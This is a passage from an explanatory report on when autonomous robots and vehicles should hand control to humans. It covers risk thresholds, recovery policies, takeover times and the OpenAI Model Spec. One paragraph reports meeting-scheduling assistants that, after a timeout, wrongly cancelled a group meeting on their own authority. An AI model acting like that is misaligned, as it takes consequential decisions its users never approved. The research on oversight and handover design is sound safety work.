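Different methods of measuring risk attitudes also give inconsistent results. People are much more risk-averse when selling a gamble than when buying one, and two methods can even rank the same two people differently by how cautious they are. No single theory fits everyone, either. The same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore advise against using REU or any other formal theory to copy someone's attitude to risk.

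Observed behaviour has real stakes, but an observer has to infer the reasons for it. Gagne and Dayan analysed the choices of 792 people in a 200-round game in which each option's chance of winning drifted. They estimated each player's CVaR level. For about 40% of players, the CVaR model explained the choices better than a model that ignored risk, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Many of those players had levels below 20%, which is strongly risk-averse.

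Gagne and Dayan then simulated risk-averse players and analysed their choices with the model that ignored risk. In that analysis, the players' caution looked like slow learning or a habit of repeating earlier choices. The CVaR model is limited too, because it doesn't separate dislike of a known risk from dislike of unknown odds. If an operator always sends the robot on the detour, the robot can't infer whether the operator dislikes a 1 per cent risk, thinks the risk is higher or is acting out of habit.

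Direct questions are cruder but surprisingly useful. In a survey of 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and others, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude to risk. Attitudes to risk in different areas of life, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5. A single underlying trait explained about 60 per cent of the variation between people, so someone's attitude to financial risk is only a rough guide to their attitude to risk when driving.

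Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting by asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The rating puts each person in one of five classes. A travel agent program might get the most cautious class to the airport six hours before an international flight, and the least cautious class one hour before. The agent then adjusts to feedback, but only within the same area of life. Clatterbuck and colleagues say this approach needs more research.

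A rough risk class may be enough for the blind crossing, where every CVaR level below about 64% leads to the detour. The larger problem is that these methods measure an individual's risk tolerance, while the robot's principal is a company. If a manager scores 7 out of 10, that score describes the manager's own tolerance. Someone with the authority to set the company's tolerance has to do so, and they may need to accept less risk than they would for themselves.

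### Telling people which kind of uncertainty they face

A robot that asks a person for a decision also has to explain the risk, which could come from chance or from too little information about the crossing. The difference should matter to an operator who can see only the robot's video feed. The operator may have traffic records that the robot lacks, but if the traffic rate is known and the car is hidden, the operator can't guess any better than the robot.

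Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people respond differently to the two explanations. In their first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses. After each estimate, they saw a price range from a simulated AI and could revise their answer. The experimenters told half of them that the width of the range came from variability in house prices, and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Participants first had to pass a test on what their explanation meant.

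The experimenters measured how far people moved towards the middle of the range:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (middle of the range − first estimate).

Someone who first says $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and changes their answer to $380,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.8. People gave less weight to wider ranges, but the label made no significant difference. Their reliance seemed to fall faster when the AI lacked knowledge, but this could have been chance (p = 0.08).

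In the second experiment, another 80 people each priced 16 homes. Half saw only the total range, while the others also saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.475 without the ratings and 0.446 with them, not a significant difference. Among people who saw the ratings, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. When both were very high, people ignored the advice completely in at least half of their answers. At each level, people responded to the two kinds about equally.

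The groups were small, so these results don't prove that the labels have no effect. They also don't show that people were wrong to rely less on uncertain advice. In the first experiment, Holstein and colleagues set the middle of wider ranges further from the true price under both labels, so it was sensible to distrust wide ranges. Estimating house prices is also very different from making a decision about physical danger.

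Still, the experiments give little reason to expect that the word "irreducible" will help an operator decide better. A more useful message would include the chance of a crash, the fact that nobody can see the road, and the operator's options. This would make clear that the operator's task is to make a decision about risk, not to guess again about the traffic.

### A standing answer and when it expires

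The company could give the robot a standing answer, such as "cross if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 1,000, otherwise ask", so that it doesn't have to ask the same question at every wall. At the blind crossing, where the chance is 1 in 100, the robot would call. If the company replied that it should take the detour, that could become a standing answer too. The robot has to estimate the chance of a crash, so turning such a rule into a reliable trigger is a separate problem.

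A standing answer can go out of date even if the company's attitude to risk stays the same. If a school opens behind the wall, a collision might do 10,000 points of harm instead of 500. Even a risk-neutral principal should then refuse any crossing with a crash risk above 0.08 per cent, which is stricter than a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Growth can have the same effect. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000 per crossing and each robot makes ten crossings a day, the daily chance of a crash is about 1 per cent for one robot but about 39 per cent for a fleet of fifty. The company may have accepted the first figure without considering the second.

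A new option can also make an old instruction to take the detour outdated. If an operator gains the power to halt the traffic, the robot can cross safely but late for a sure return of 6. The detour returns 2, so a robot that still follows the instruction gives up 4 points minus the penalty for a call every time. The company should therefore record the harm, number of crossings and available options it assumed, and review the rule when any of them changes.

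Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome, an agent could tell the user how likely it was and ask whether to keep making such decisions. This gives the user a concrete case to consider. However, a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows about one crash in a thousand crossings, so a crash at that rate isn't evidence that the rule was wrong. If the agent asks only after crashes, the user may give more cautious answers than they would on an ordinary day. Asking at fixed intervals would avoid this.

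### Written rules for AI models

Companies that develop AI models also set rules in advance about the risks their models may take. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers can change many of the defaults, but not the highest-level rules, which mostly forbid actions such as contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. A model that follows these rules resembles an agent that copies its user's attitude to risk within fixed limits.

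The document tells models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also tells them to ask clarifying questions where appropriate if an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. For example, a user who asks a model to "clean up my desktop" probably doesn't want it to delete every file. Asking the user which files to delete is a learning-driven query, because the user knows the answer. Such a query doesn't help when neither the user nor the model can predict the outcome of a deletion.

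OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarises further guidance on side effects. Models should minimise irreversible actions, keep their actions proportionate to the goal, reduce bad surprises and favour reversible approaches, while balancing these aims against finishing the task quickly and effectively. OpenAI presents the list as a guide for grey areas, not as a mechanical rule.

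Suppose a database update has a 1 per cent chance of permanently destroying some records. If the model can make a backup first, the guidance clearly favours doing so. If no backup is possible, the model still has to judge how much delay to accept for a smaller chance of losing the records. A user can settle that by setting a standing limit on risk, as the company can for its robot.

Under the *Model Spec*, a model should default to inaction when two of the highest-level principles conflict. That works for a delivery robot still on the pavement, where doing nothing makes a delivery late, but it would be dangerous for one that has already rolled into the road.

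## The threshold that triggers a handover

A company may accept a crash risk of up to 1 in 1,000, but the robot still has to check each crossing against that limit. The rule that makes this check is the trigger. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. It estimates the distribution of returns that would follow and calculates a measure of the tail, such as CVaR at the 5% level.
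3. It compares this measure with a limit, the handover threshold.
4. It acts if the measure is on the safe side of the limit, and otherwise hands over control.

Designs differ mainly in the third step, where the limit can be a fixed number, a number that adjusts to the agent's recent estimates, or the tail that someone else could achieve by taking over.

### Fixed limits

A fixed CVaR limit corresponds to the same crash risk on every street. If the chance of a crash, p, is at most 5 per cent, crossing has a CVaR of 10 − 10,200p at the 5 per cent level. The limit of −50 used earlier therefore corresponds to a crash risk of about 0.59 per cent, so the robot hands over at the blind crossing, where the risk is 1 per cent. To cap the crash risk at 1 in 1,000, the company would have to set the limit at −0.2.

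Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, tested a fixed threshold using a simulated truck at a junction where obstacles hid the crossing traffic. A neural network predicted the distribution of returns, which ran from about −10 for a collision to +10 for getting across. When the standard deviation of this distribution reached the threshold, a backup policy stopped the truck before the junction if it still had room to brake.

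| Limit on the standard deviation | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| 4 | 0.9% | 33.5 s |
| 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |

A limit of 3 prevented about 70 per cent of the collisions and added less than two seconds per crossing. Preventing the last few collisions added another 22 seconds. Hoel and colleagues also trained trucks to maximise CVaR, without a backup policy. The truck trained at the 10 per cent level had the same 0.2 per cent collision rate as the truck with a limit of 2, but took 45.0 seconds to cross. In this test, a risk-neutral truck with a backup policy lost less time than a truck trained to maximise CVaR. The collision rates are higher than they would be on a real road, because the simulated cars never braked for the truck.

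A fixed limit also depends on what the agent measures. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine three warning signs into one score and intervene when it exceeds 0.3. The signs are a mismatch between planned and actual steering (r₁), a short time to collision with a threatening object (r₂) and unusual laser-scanner readings (r₃). Each runs from 0 to 1, and

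score = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁) × (1 − 0.4r₂) × (1 − 0.3r₃).

Wasif and colleagues want a single strong sign to be enough to raise the alarm. With these weights, however, neither the steering sign nor the scanner sign can push the score above 0.3 alone, even at its maximum. Only the time to collision can, when r₂ exceeds 0.75. But at the blind crossing the robot can't see anything approaching, so all three signs would be close to zero and the robot would cross.

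Their system also blends the proposed action with a safer one instead of switching completely. Blending works well for slightly harder braking or slightly gentler steering. It would be dangerous at the crossing, because a mixture of going and stopping could leave the robot in the middle of the road.

### Limits that follow recent values

A fixed limit is hard to choose for an agent that is still learning, because its uncertainty estimates rise and fall as it trains. Some systems therefore set the limit at a percentile of the agent's recent estimates. With a limit at the 90th percentile, the agent hands over whenever its current estimate is higher than 90 per cent of the recent ones.

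Such a trigger fires on about a tenth of steps no matter how dangerous the setting is. If every crossing became ten times safer, the estimates and the limit would fall together, and the riskiest tenth would still exceed the limit. The table shows what happens over 1,000 crossings if some are blind and the rest carry no risk. It assumes that small errors in the estimates determine how equally risky crossings are ranked.

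| Blind crossings | Handovers, fixed limit | Handovers, 90th percentile | Needless handovers, 90th percentile | Average crashes, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 300 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 2 |

On the safe route, each handover to a policy that always detours loses 8 points without any benefit. On the most dangerous route, the robot still makes 200 blind crossings itself, which cause two crashes on average.

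A sudden change of setting changes the handover rate only temporarily. Suppose the limit is based on the last 1,000 risk estimates, and the robot moves from quiet streets to a district where every crossing is blind. It hands over at roughly the first 100 crossings. By then, blind crossings fill the top tenth of its record, so a 1 per cent risk is no longer high enough to trigger a handover.

Percentile thresholds make more sense for rationing human attention. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses them to train robots that learn by imitating a human supervisor. The robot calls the supervisor when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. Novelty is how much the actions chosen by several copies of the robot's policy differ, and risk is the estimated chance that the robot will fail to complete the task. The supervisor chooses the share of steps on which the robot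 may call, and the system sets both thresholds at the matching percentile of past values.

On a simulated task in which the robot threads a ring over a peg, the budget for calls to the supervisor was 1 per cent of steps. The novelty gate triggered calls on 1.15 per cent of steps and the risk gate on 0.79 per cent. Each gate's rate was close to the budget, but together they made nearly twice as many calls as the budget allowed.

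### Expert advice at simulated junctions

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel et al., 2026) applied percentile thresholds to both kinds of uncertainty. The agent learned to drive through junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA driving simulator. It received a camera image and a laser scan and controlled only the car's acceleration, while a separate program steered. During training, it could hand the choice of acceleration to an expert program.

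The agent has an ensemble of critics, each of which predicts the quantiles of the return for every action. It prefers the action with the highest CVaR, averaged over the critics. The epistemic trigger measures how much the critics disagree about the tail:

epistemic uncertainty = average over actions of (variance of CVaR across the critics).

The aleatoric trigger considers only the preferred action. It first averages the critics' predictions at each quantile in the lower tail, and then measures how widely these averages vary:

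aleatoric uncertainty = variance of the averaged quantiles across the lower tail.

The agent stores past values of each quantity in a separate buffer and requests advice when either quantity exceeds a chosen percentile of its buffer. Abouelazm and colleagues also tried an epistemic trigger that compares the critics' full distributions instead of their CVaRs, but it generally did slightly worse.

The aleatoric formula measures the spread within the tail but ignores how bad the tail is. Suppose roadworks have closed the detour, so that crossing is the robot's only route, and the tail is the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. At a crash risk of 1 per cent, a fifth of the tail consists of crashes and the variance is about 41,600. The variance peaks at about 65,000 when the risk is 2.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, every outcome in the tail is a crash, so the variance is zero and an alarm based on it alone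 would not sound.

After a call, the agent follows the expert for a set number of steps, called the commitment period. It must then drive alone for a cooldown period before it can ask again. A budget caps the share of training in which it can receive advice. The table gives the agent's success rate in test drives without the expert, at two traffic densities measured relative to the simulator's maximum.

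| Training | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.670 | 0.553 |
| Periods of 1 step, 50% budget | 0.673 | 0.527 |
| Periods of 5 steps, 25% budget | 0.694 | 0.577 |
| Periods of 5 steps, 50% budget | 0.735 | 0.607 |
| Periods of 5 steps, 75% budget | 0.642 | 0.471 |
| Periods of 5 steps, 75% budget, early stopping | 0.721 | 0.593 |

Single steps of advice had little benefit, probably because the agent sees very little of a manoeuvre in one step. Five steps at a time worked best, and ten did slightly worse. With a 75 per cent budget, the agent drove worse than one that had never received advice, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to excessive reliance on the expert.

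Early stopping reversed most of that damage. Under this rule, the agent takes back control once the probability that its own action has a better CVaR than the expert's passes a threshold, which falls with each step of advice. At the 50 per cent budget, however, early stopping made the results slightly worse.

The best setting improves results by 6.5 and 5.4 percentage points. Each result comes from only three training runs, and standard deviations in these comparisons reach about 6 points, so the improvement is likely but its size is uncertain.

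These results are weak evidence about irreducible risk because the expert had access to the state of every vehicle, including cars hidden from the agent. Much of the risk that the agent's formula labelled aleatoric could therefore have been reduced by asking the expert. The test drives also measured what the agent had learned from the advice, so the calls were learning-driven queries. The experiments never tested either trigger alone, so they can't show whether the aleatoric trigger contributed anything.

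A later experiment comes closer to testing irreducible risk. After training, Abouelazm and colleagues made the car brake to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a separate set of validation drives. The success rate rose from 0.735 to 0.761 at the lower density and from 0.607 to 0.672 at the higher one. The car brakes without consulting anyone who knows more. It could not score well by never moving, because running out of time counts as a failure.

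The result was less clear for agents trained with the other epistemic formula. With braking, they reached 0.714 at the lower density, while the best of them had reached 0.726 without it. Stopping also gives a car time to see more of the traffic, so part of the benefit may come from that information. At the blind crossing, though, waiting wouldn't reveal the next hidden car.

This guard's limit is a percentile calculated once from the validation drives and then kept fixed. More than a tenth of steps can therefore exceed it in heavy traffic, and fewer than a tenth on an empty road.

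### Comparing the agent with the recipient

A fixed limit and a percentile both ignore what will happen after the handover. A comparative rule hands over only if

recipient's CVaR − cost of switching > agent's CVaR.

The agent's CVaR can be that of the action it has proposed or that of its best available action. The table shows both versions for the blind crossing, where the robot has proposed to cross and a switch deducts 1 point. Crossing has a CVaR of −92, and the detour, the robot's best action, has a CVaR of 2.

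| Who would take over | Their CVaR at 5% | Fixed limit of −50 | Compared with the proposal | Compared with the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator with the same view who would cross | −92 | Hand over | Keep control | Keep control |
| A fallback policy that takes the detour | 2 | Hand over | Hand over | Keep control |
| An operator who can halt traffic | 6 | Hand over | Hand over | Hand over |
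| A person who can see the road | 8.4 | Hand over | Hand over | Hand over |

The fixed limit calls the first operator to no benefit, and it can also fail to call when a handover would help. At a crossing with a 0.3 per cent crash risk, crossing is rated about −21, so an alarm set at −50 does not go off even though the detour is rated 2. The fallback policy is better than the proposed crossing, even after the switching cost, at any crash risk above about 0.09 per cent.

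If the robot keeps control because its best action is the detour, it has to take the detour, since the comparison doesn't justify keeping control in order to cross.

The recipient's tail risk is hard to estimate. The early-stopping rule of Abouelazm and colleagues compares the agent's action with the expert's, but the agent rates the expert's action with its own critics. Those critics can't account for a car that only the expert sees, so the agent may take back control just when the expert's view matters most. A comparative rule also never hands a decision to someone who would do no better than the agent, even if the company has reserved that decision for itself, so the company has to add a separate rule for reserved decisions.

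A system can also learn the comparison from experience. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a scheduler chooses among three controllers for a robot arm: the policy being trained, one that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and one that follows a scripted plan. The scheduler picks the controller with the highest predicted value. Its training reward subtracts a penalty for each call to either of the last two controllers and for using them for long periods.

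On five real tasks, including inserting a USB connector and folding a towel, the trained policies succeeded 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for *UniIntervene* (2026), an earlier method that intervenes at a fixed threshold. Humans controlled 0.77 per cent of training steps under the new method and 18.8 per cent under the earlier one. But Lin and colleagues compare average returns, and a robot that did the same at the blind crossing would cross, because 4.9 is more than 2. Comparing tails requires reliable estimates of rare crashes, which a few hours of practice can't supply.

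Predicting how useful the human will be can also reduce needless calls. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an alert system on records of past missions. Its network learned when to call, and also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much progress would follow human help. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking images for another task.

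| Per ten-minute session | Alert when stuck or slow | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by useful help | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Area explored | 596 m² | 678 m² |

The participants also reported a lower workload with the learned alerts. They were able to help because they could find a way round obstacles that had stopped the robot. At the blind crossing, a system like this should learn that an operator with the same view can't help, and stop asking for help there.

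### Separate gates for danger and unfamiliarity

A robot can need help because a situation is dangerous or because its estimates there are unreliable. Hoque and colleagues tested whether one gate could cover both cases by training a robot with both a risk gate and a novelty gate, then with each one removed. Without help, the robot threaded the ring in 73 of 100 attempts after training with both gates, and in 49 after training with either gate removed. When it could call the supervisor during the test, it succeeded in all 20 attempts with both gates, in 18 without the risk gate and in 12 without the novelty gate.

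*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) makes a similar comparison for robots that learn by reinforcement, including a real arm inserting a USB connector near a motherboard. One network estimates the chance of a future safety violation and how little evidence supports that estimate. If either number reaches its threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm somewhere safer. Shithil and Liu trained this policy beforehand on recoveries performed by human operators. They set both thresholds once, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs.

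The table gives the results on the real arm, averaged over three training sessions of three hours each.

| What triggers recovery | Final success rate | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 56 |
| Risk only | 66% | 32 |
| Risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

Across this task and two simulated ones, the combined gate had 23.5 per cent fewer unsafe events than the risk gate alone and 31.1 per cent fewer than the uncertainty gate alone. Nearly all of these events happened in simulation, so the totals are weak evidence about the real arm. In the direct comparison on the arm, which is more convincing, adding the uncertainty gate halved the number of unsafe events. It also helped when Shithil and Liu tried two different styles of recovery.

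Most of the danger in these experiments came from robots that were still learning, and a better policy could avoid it, so the thresholds were high. The recovery policy on the real arm took over because of risk only when the predicted chance of a violation reached 0.65, and the lowest risk threshold in the three tasks was 0.44. A robot with such a threshold would ignore a 1 per cent chance of a crash. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would work only if the network could distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk, and a hundred calibration runs are far too few to check that.

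Some systems hand over only when two scores both cross their thresholds. *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) uses this rule for a simulated robot arm that runs a small model and can switch to a larger one on a server. The first score measures how unfamiliar the scene is, and the second measures how much the small model's proposed movements vary. Either score can rise during a run that is going well, so requiring both avoids some false alarms.

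That rule would be a mistake for irreducible risk, because a gate based on unfamiliarity won't trigger a handover at a familiar blind crossing. A gate for known danger has to be able to trigger a handover by itself.

### Calibrating on successful runs

Nishio set the thresholds so that few of the small model's successful runs would raise an alarm. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, also calibrate on successful runs, but use those of human experts. Their system compares the robot's camera images and planned movements with those from earlier successes. It hands over only after several poor matches in a row, so a brief fluctuation in the score doesn't cause a switch.

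This works when failures look different from successes before they happen, as when a gripper has missed its object. At the blind crossing, successes and failures look the same until the car appears. Since 99 crossings in 100 succeed, the successful runs will include many crossings, and the system will learn to treat the crossing as normal. Waiting for several warnings in a row is also risky there, because the robot may be in the road before the last one arrives.

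The limit has to come from the principal's tolerance for risk, because a record of successes doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. Calibration can only check whether the robot's estimate of the risk is accurate.

### Measuring a trigger

The obvious measures of a trigger are how many disasters it misses, how many false alarms it raises and how much of the time a human is in control. Shithil and Liu report on the first two. On the USB task in familiar conditions, the system caught 82 per cent of unsafe runs and left 86 per cent of safe runs alone. With distracting objects and different cable layouts, those figures were 57 and 91 per cent.

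The average of the two shares, called balanced accuracy, fell from 0.84 to 0.74. This average gives both kinds of error equal weight, but their consequences depend on the task. Suppose the robot has some clue about the hidden car and makes 10,000 crossings, of which 100 would end in a crash. Missing another 1% of the crashes means one more crash, which loses 502 points compared with the detour. False alarms on another 1% of the safe crossings mean 99 more needless detours, which lose 792 points. A risk-neutral company would accept the extra crash to avoid those detours, though a cautious one would not.

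When the robot cannot tell which blind crossings would end in a crash, outcomes are a poor way to judge individual alarms. A trigger that fires at every blind crossing prevents one crash per 100 alarms, so 99 per cent of its alarms are false when judged by outcome. A trigger that fires at a random tenth of blind crossings has the same share of false alarms but misses nine in ten crashes.

A fairer test compares each crossing's true risk with the principal's limit. The trigger misses a crossing if the risk is above the limit and it does not fire, and gives a false alarm if the risk is below the limit and it fires. On the route with 300 blind crossings, the 90th-percentile trigger misses two-thirds of the crossings above the limit. On the route with no blind crossings, it has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The tester needs to know the true risks, usually from a simulator or a long traffic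 record.

Time under human control also needs a careful definition. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the learning policy was not in charge for 56 per cent of training steps. Humans controlled only 0.77 per cent, and the automatic assistants controlled all the others. Frequent interruptions can be a burden too, even if they are short. Hoque and colleagues measure the supervisor's burden as

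burden = number of handovers × (delay per handover + human actions per handover).

If each handover has a delay of 20 steps, ten handovers of 5 actions each give a burden of 250. Two handovers of 25 actions each give a burden of 90, although the human performs 50 actions in both cases.

None of these measures shows that a handover improved the result, because none compares it with what would have happened without the handover. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison by replaying 40 situations in simulation, once with human help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

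Nishio also ran every episode without a handover, to show which alarms were needless. The small model alone succeeded in 83.8 per cent of 500 test episodes across ten tasks, and handing over at the calibrated thresholds raised this to 94.4 per cent. With a much more sensitive trigger, the success rate was 82.8 per cent, slightly worse than never handing over. That trigger interrupted 382 episodes that the small model would have completed, and 75 of them then failed.

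## Who takes over, and when the agent gets control back

Like the needless handovers in Nishio's experiment, a handover at the blind crossing can make things worse, depending on who or what receives control.

| Recipient | Effect on the gamble | Response time | Makes things worse when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human who acts | Can add options, such as halting the traffic | Seconds | The human has no time to understand the scene |
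| A human who approves or refuses | Settles only whether the robot crosses | Seconds to minutes | Nobody answers, or the answer is wrong |
| A learned recovery policy | Steers towards states it rates as safer | One control step | The danger is unlike those in its training |
| A fixed safe stop | Avoids the crossing if the robot is still on the pavement | One control step, plus braking | The robot is already in the road |

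Remote staff at self-driving car companies mostly advise or approve. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely, at up to 10 mph. It cites research suggesting that a communication delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, but Tesla gave no figure.

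Such delays matter less when a person only approves a plan, because reading the scene takes much longer than the delay. Wrong answers are a bigger danger. A Waymo car once relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

### Stopping in the wrong place

A fixed safe stop needs neither a human nor any learning, and a robot that stops on the pavement avoids the traffic. A robot travelling at 6 km/h crosses a 6-metre road in 3.6 seconds, but if it stops halfway and waits a minute for instructions, it spends about 18 times as long in the road. If every second in the road carried the same chance of a crash, the total risk would rise from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because drivers can avoid a stationary robot more easily than one that has just rolled out from behind a wall.

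During the San Francisco power cut, videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Some blocked other robotaxis. A comment published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that staff might have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

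Stopping is a safe fallback only if the robot still has somewhere safe to stop. Several companies design their cars to pull over if they can't reach a remote assistant in time, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that this assumes the car can get off the road without guidance.

### Learned recovery policies

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divided the agent into two policies. The task policy pursues reward, and the recovery policy tries to get the agent out of danger. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates

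risk = sum over future steps t of γᵗ × (probability of a safety violation at step t).

The recovery policy acts whenever the risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold. The discount factor γ lowers the estimated risk of distant violations, so with γ at 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, even a certain violation triggers recovery only when it is five or fewer steps away.

On six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, the ratio was three times as high, though each method had only three training runs. The researchers first trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations, which they produced by, for instance, steering towards obstacles. A delivery company could collect collisions with cars this way only in a simulator.

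In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, which shows that the trigger had detected the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the agent could call a human at those moments instead. But the critic learns from runs in which both policies act, so its estimate already accounts for a later rescue. A high score can therefore mean that rescue is likely to fail, and a human called at that point would have just as little room to act.

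*UniIntervene* uses a recovery policy to reduce the work of people who supervise robots in training. It looks for a lack of progress:

risk = (1 − V) × weighted sum of recent shortfalls in progress.

Here V is the estimated value of the robot's situation, and it rises towards 1 as the robot nears success. Recent shortfalls in V count most towards the risk, so a brief setback has little effect. When the risk reaches a threshold, the system searches its memory for a similar failure and a good state that the robot reached later in the same run. The recovery policy then steers the robot towards that state.

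The table compares it with HIL-SERL, in which a human decides when to step in. Each figure is an average over five tasks on a real robot arm. The second test comes from *UniIntervene++*, and some of its tasks were different.

| Test | Measure | HIL-SERL | UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Successful attempts | 81% | 88% |
| Original | Steps under human control | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Later | Successful attempts | 83.7% | 83.7% |
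| Later | Steps under human control | 54.0% | 18.8% |

The difference in success in the first test could be chance, since each method had 100 attempts, and it disappeared in the second test. The saving in human work appeared in both tests.

Neither recovery policy would help much at the blind crossing. The robot makes normal progress until a car hits it, so UniIntervene would detect no problem, and a 1 per cent risk is far below the 0.3 threshold in the example above.

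### How early to call a driver

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles about drivers taking over from automated cars. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, the mean was 2.72 seconds, but individual study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

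A driver who has made a first input may still be dealing with the danger. Studies that recommended a time budget set it, on average, 6 seconds longer than the takeover time. The average takeover time in those studies was 2.65 seconds, so a driver would need about 8.65 seconds in total.

*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) calculates the time available as the distance to the hazard, minus a safety distance, divided by speed. Rearranging this gives the point at which the trigger must fire:

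trigger distance = safety distance + speed × time needed.

The table leaves out the safety distance.

| Speed | Average takeover (2.72 s) | Takeover plus buffer (8.65 s) | Slowest study average (19.79 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 4.5 m | 14 m | 33 m |
| 50 km/h | 38 m | 120 m | 275 m |
| 100 km/h | 76 m | 240 m | 550 m |

Real cars can fall far short of this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports road tests in which two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres in that time.

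Averages also hide slow drivers. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9.2, the average is 2.72 seconds, but the common budget of 7 seconds is still too short for the tenth. Drivers may, however, treat very early requests as false alarms and ignore them. Liang and colleagues therefore favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation.

### When a late handover is worse than none

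A human who takes over at the most dangerous moment starts with less information than the agent, which has been tracking the scene. Drivers given little time to take over respond faster, but Liang and colleagues report that they also tend to overreact and perform worse.

Suppose the robot is halfway across the road when a car appears 2.5 seconds away. If the robot keeps going, it reaches the far side in 1.8 seconds. If it stops and calls an operator with an average takeover time, the car arrives before the operator touches the controls. Unless the driver brakes or swerves, the handover causes a crash that the robot would have avoided by continuing.

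The robot should therefore call the operator before it leaves the pavement. Calling earlier doesn't change the 1 per cent risk of crossing, but it lets the operator take a minute to answer without putting anyone in danger.

### Planning for a human who does not answer

Agents with adjustable autonomy change how much they decide for themselves. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. An early version waited indefinitely when a user didn't reply, which left colleagues sitting in the meeting room. The researchers then let each assistant decide for itself after five minutes without a reply. One wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the five minutes ran out, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

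Scerri and colleagues replaced these fixed rules with planned sequences. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. A sequence can also include a step that delays the deadline, such as postponing the meeting once by a longer period. Slowing a car has a similar effect, since halving its speed doubles the time it takes to reach a given point.

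The value of a sequence depends on how good each party's decision is, how likely an answer is at each moment and how much waiting reduces the return. Suppose the robot calls an operator who can halt the traffic, for a return of 6. There is an 80 per cent chance that the operator is at the desk and will answer after a random delay averaging 10 seconds. Otherwise no one will answer. Each second of waiting loses 0.05 points, and when time runs out the robot takes the detour.

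| Longest wait | Expected return |
|---|---|
| No call | 2.00 |
| 10 seconds | 3.67 |
| 33 seconds | 4.37 |
| 60 seconds | 4.19 |
| 5 minutes | 1.80 |

The best limit on waiting for the operator is about 33 seconds. By then, the chance that the operator is at the desk has fallen to about 12.5 per cent, so the expected benefit of waiting another second no longer exceeds the 0.05 points lost by waiting. A five-minute limit is worse than never calling the operator.

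What the robot does when time runs out matters as much as the time limit. If it crossed after 33 seconds without a reply, it would take the same risk that prompted the call. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), whose drivers could be asleep, sounded a warning every 5 seconds, switched to a continuous tone after 25 seconds and came to a stop after 30.

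### When one incident makes another more likely

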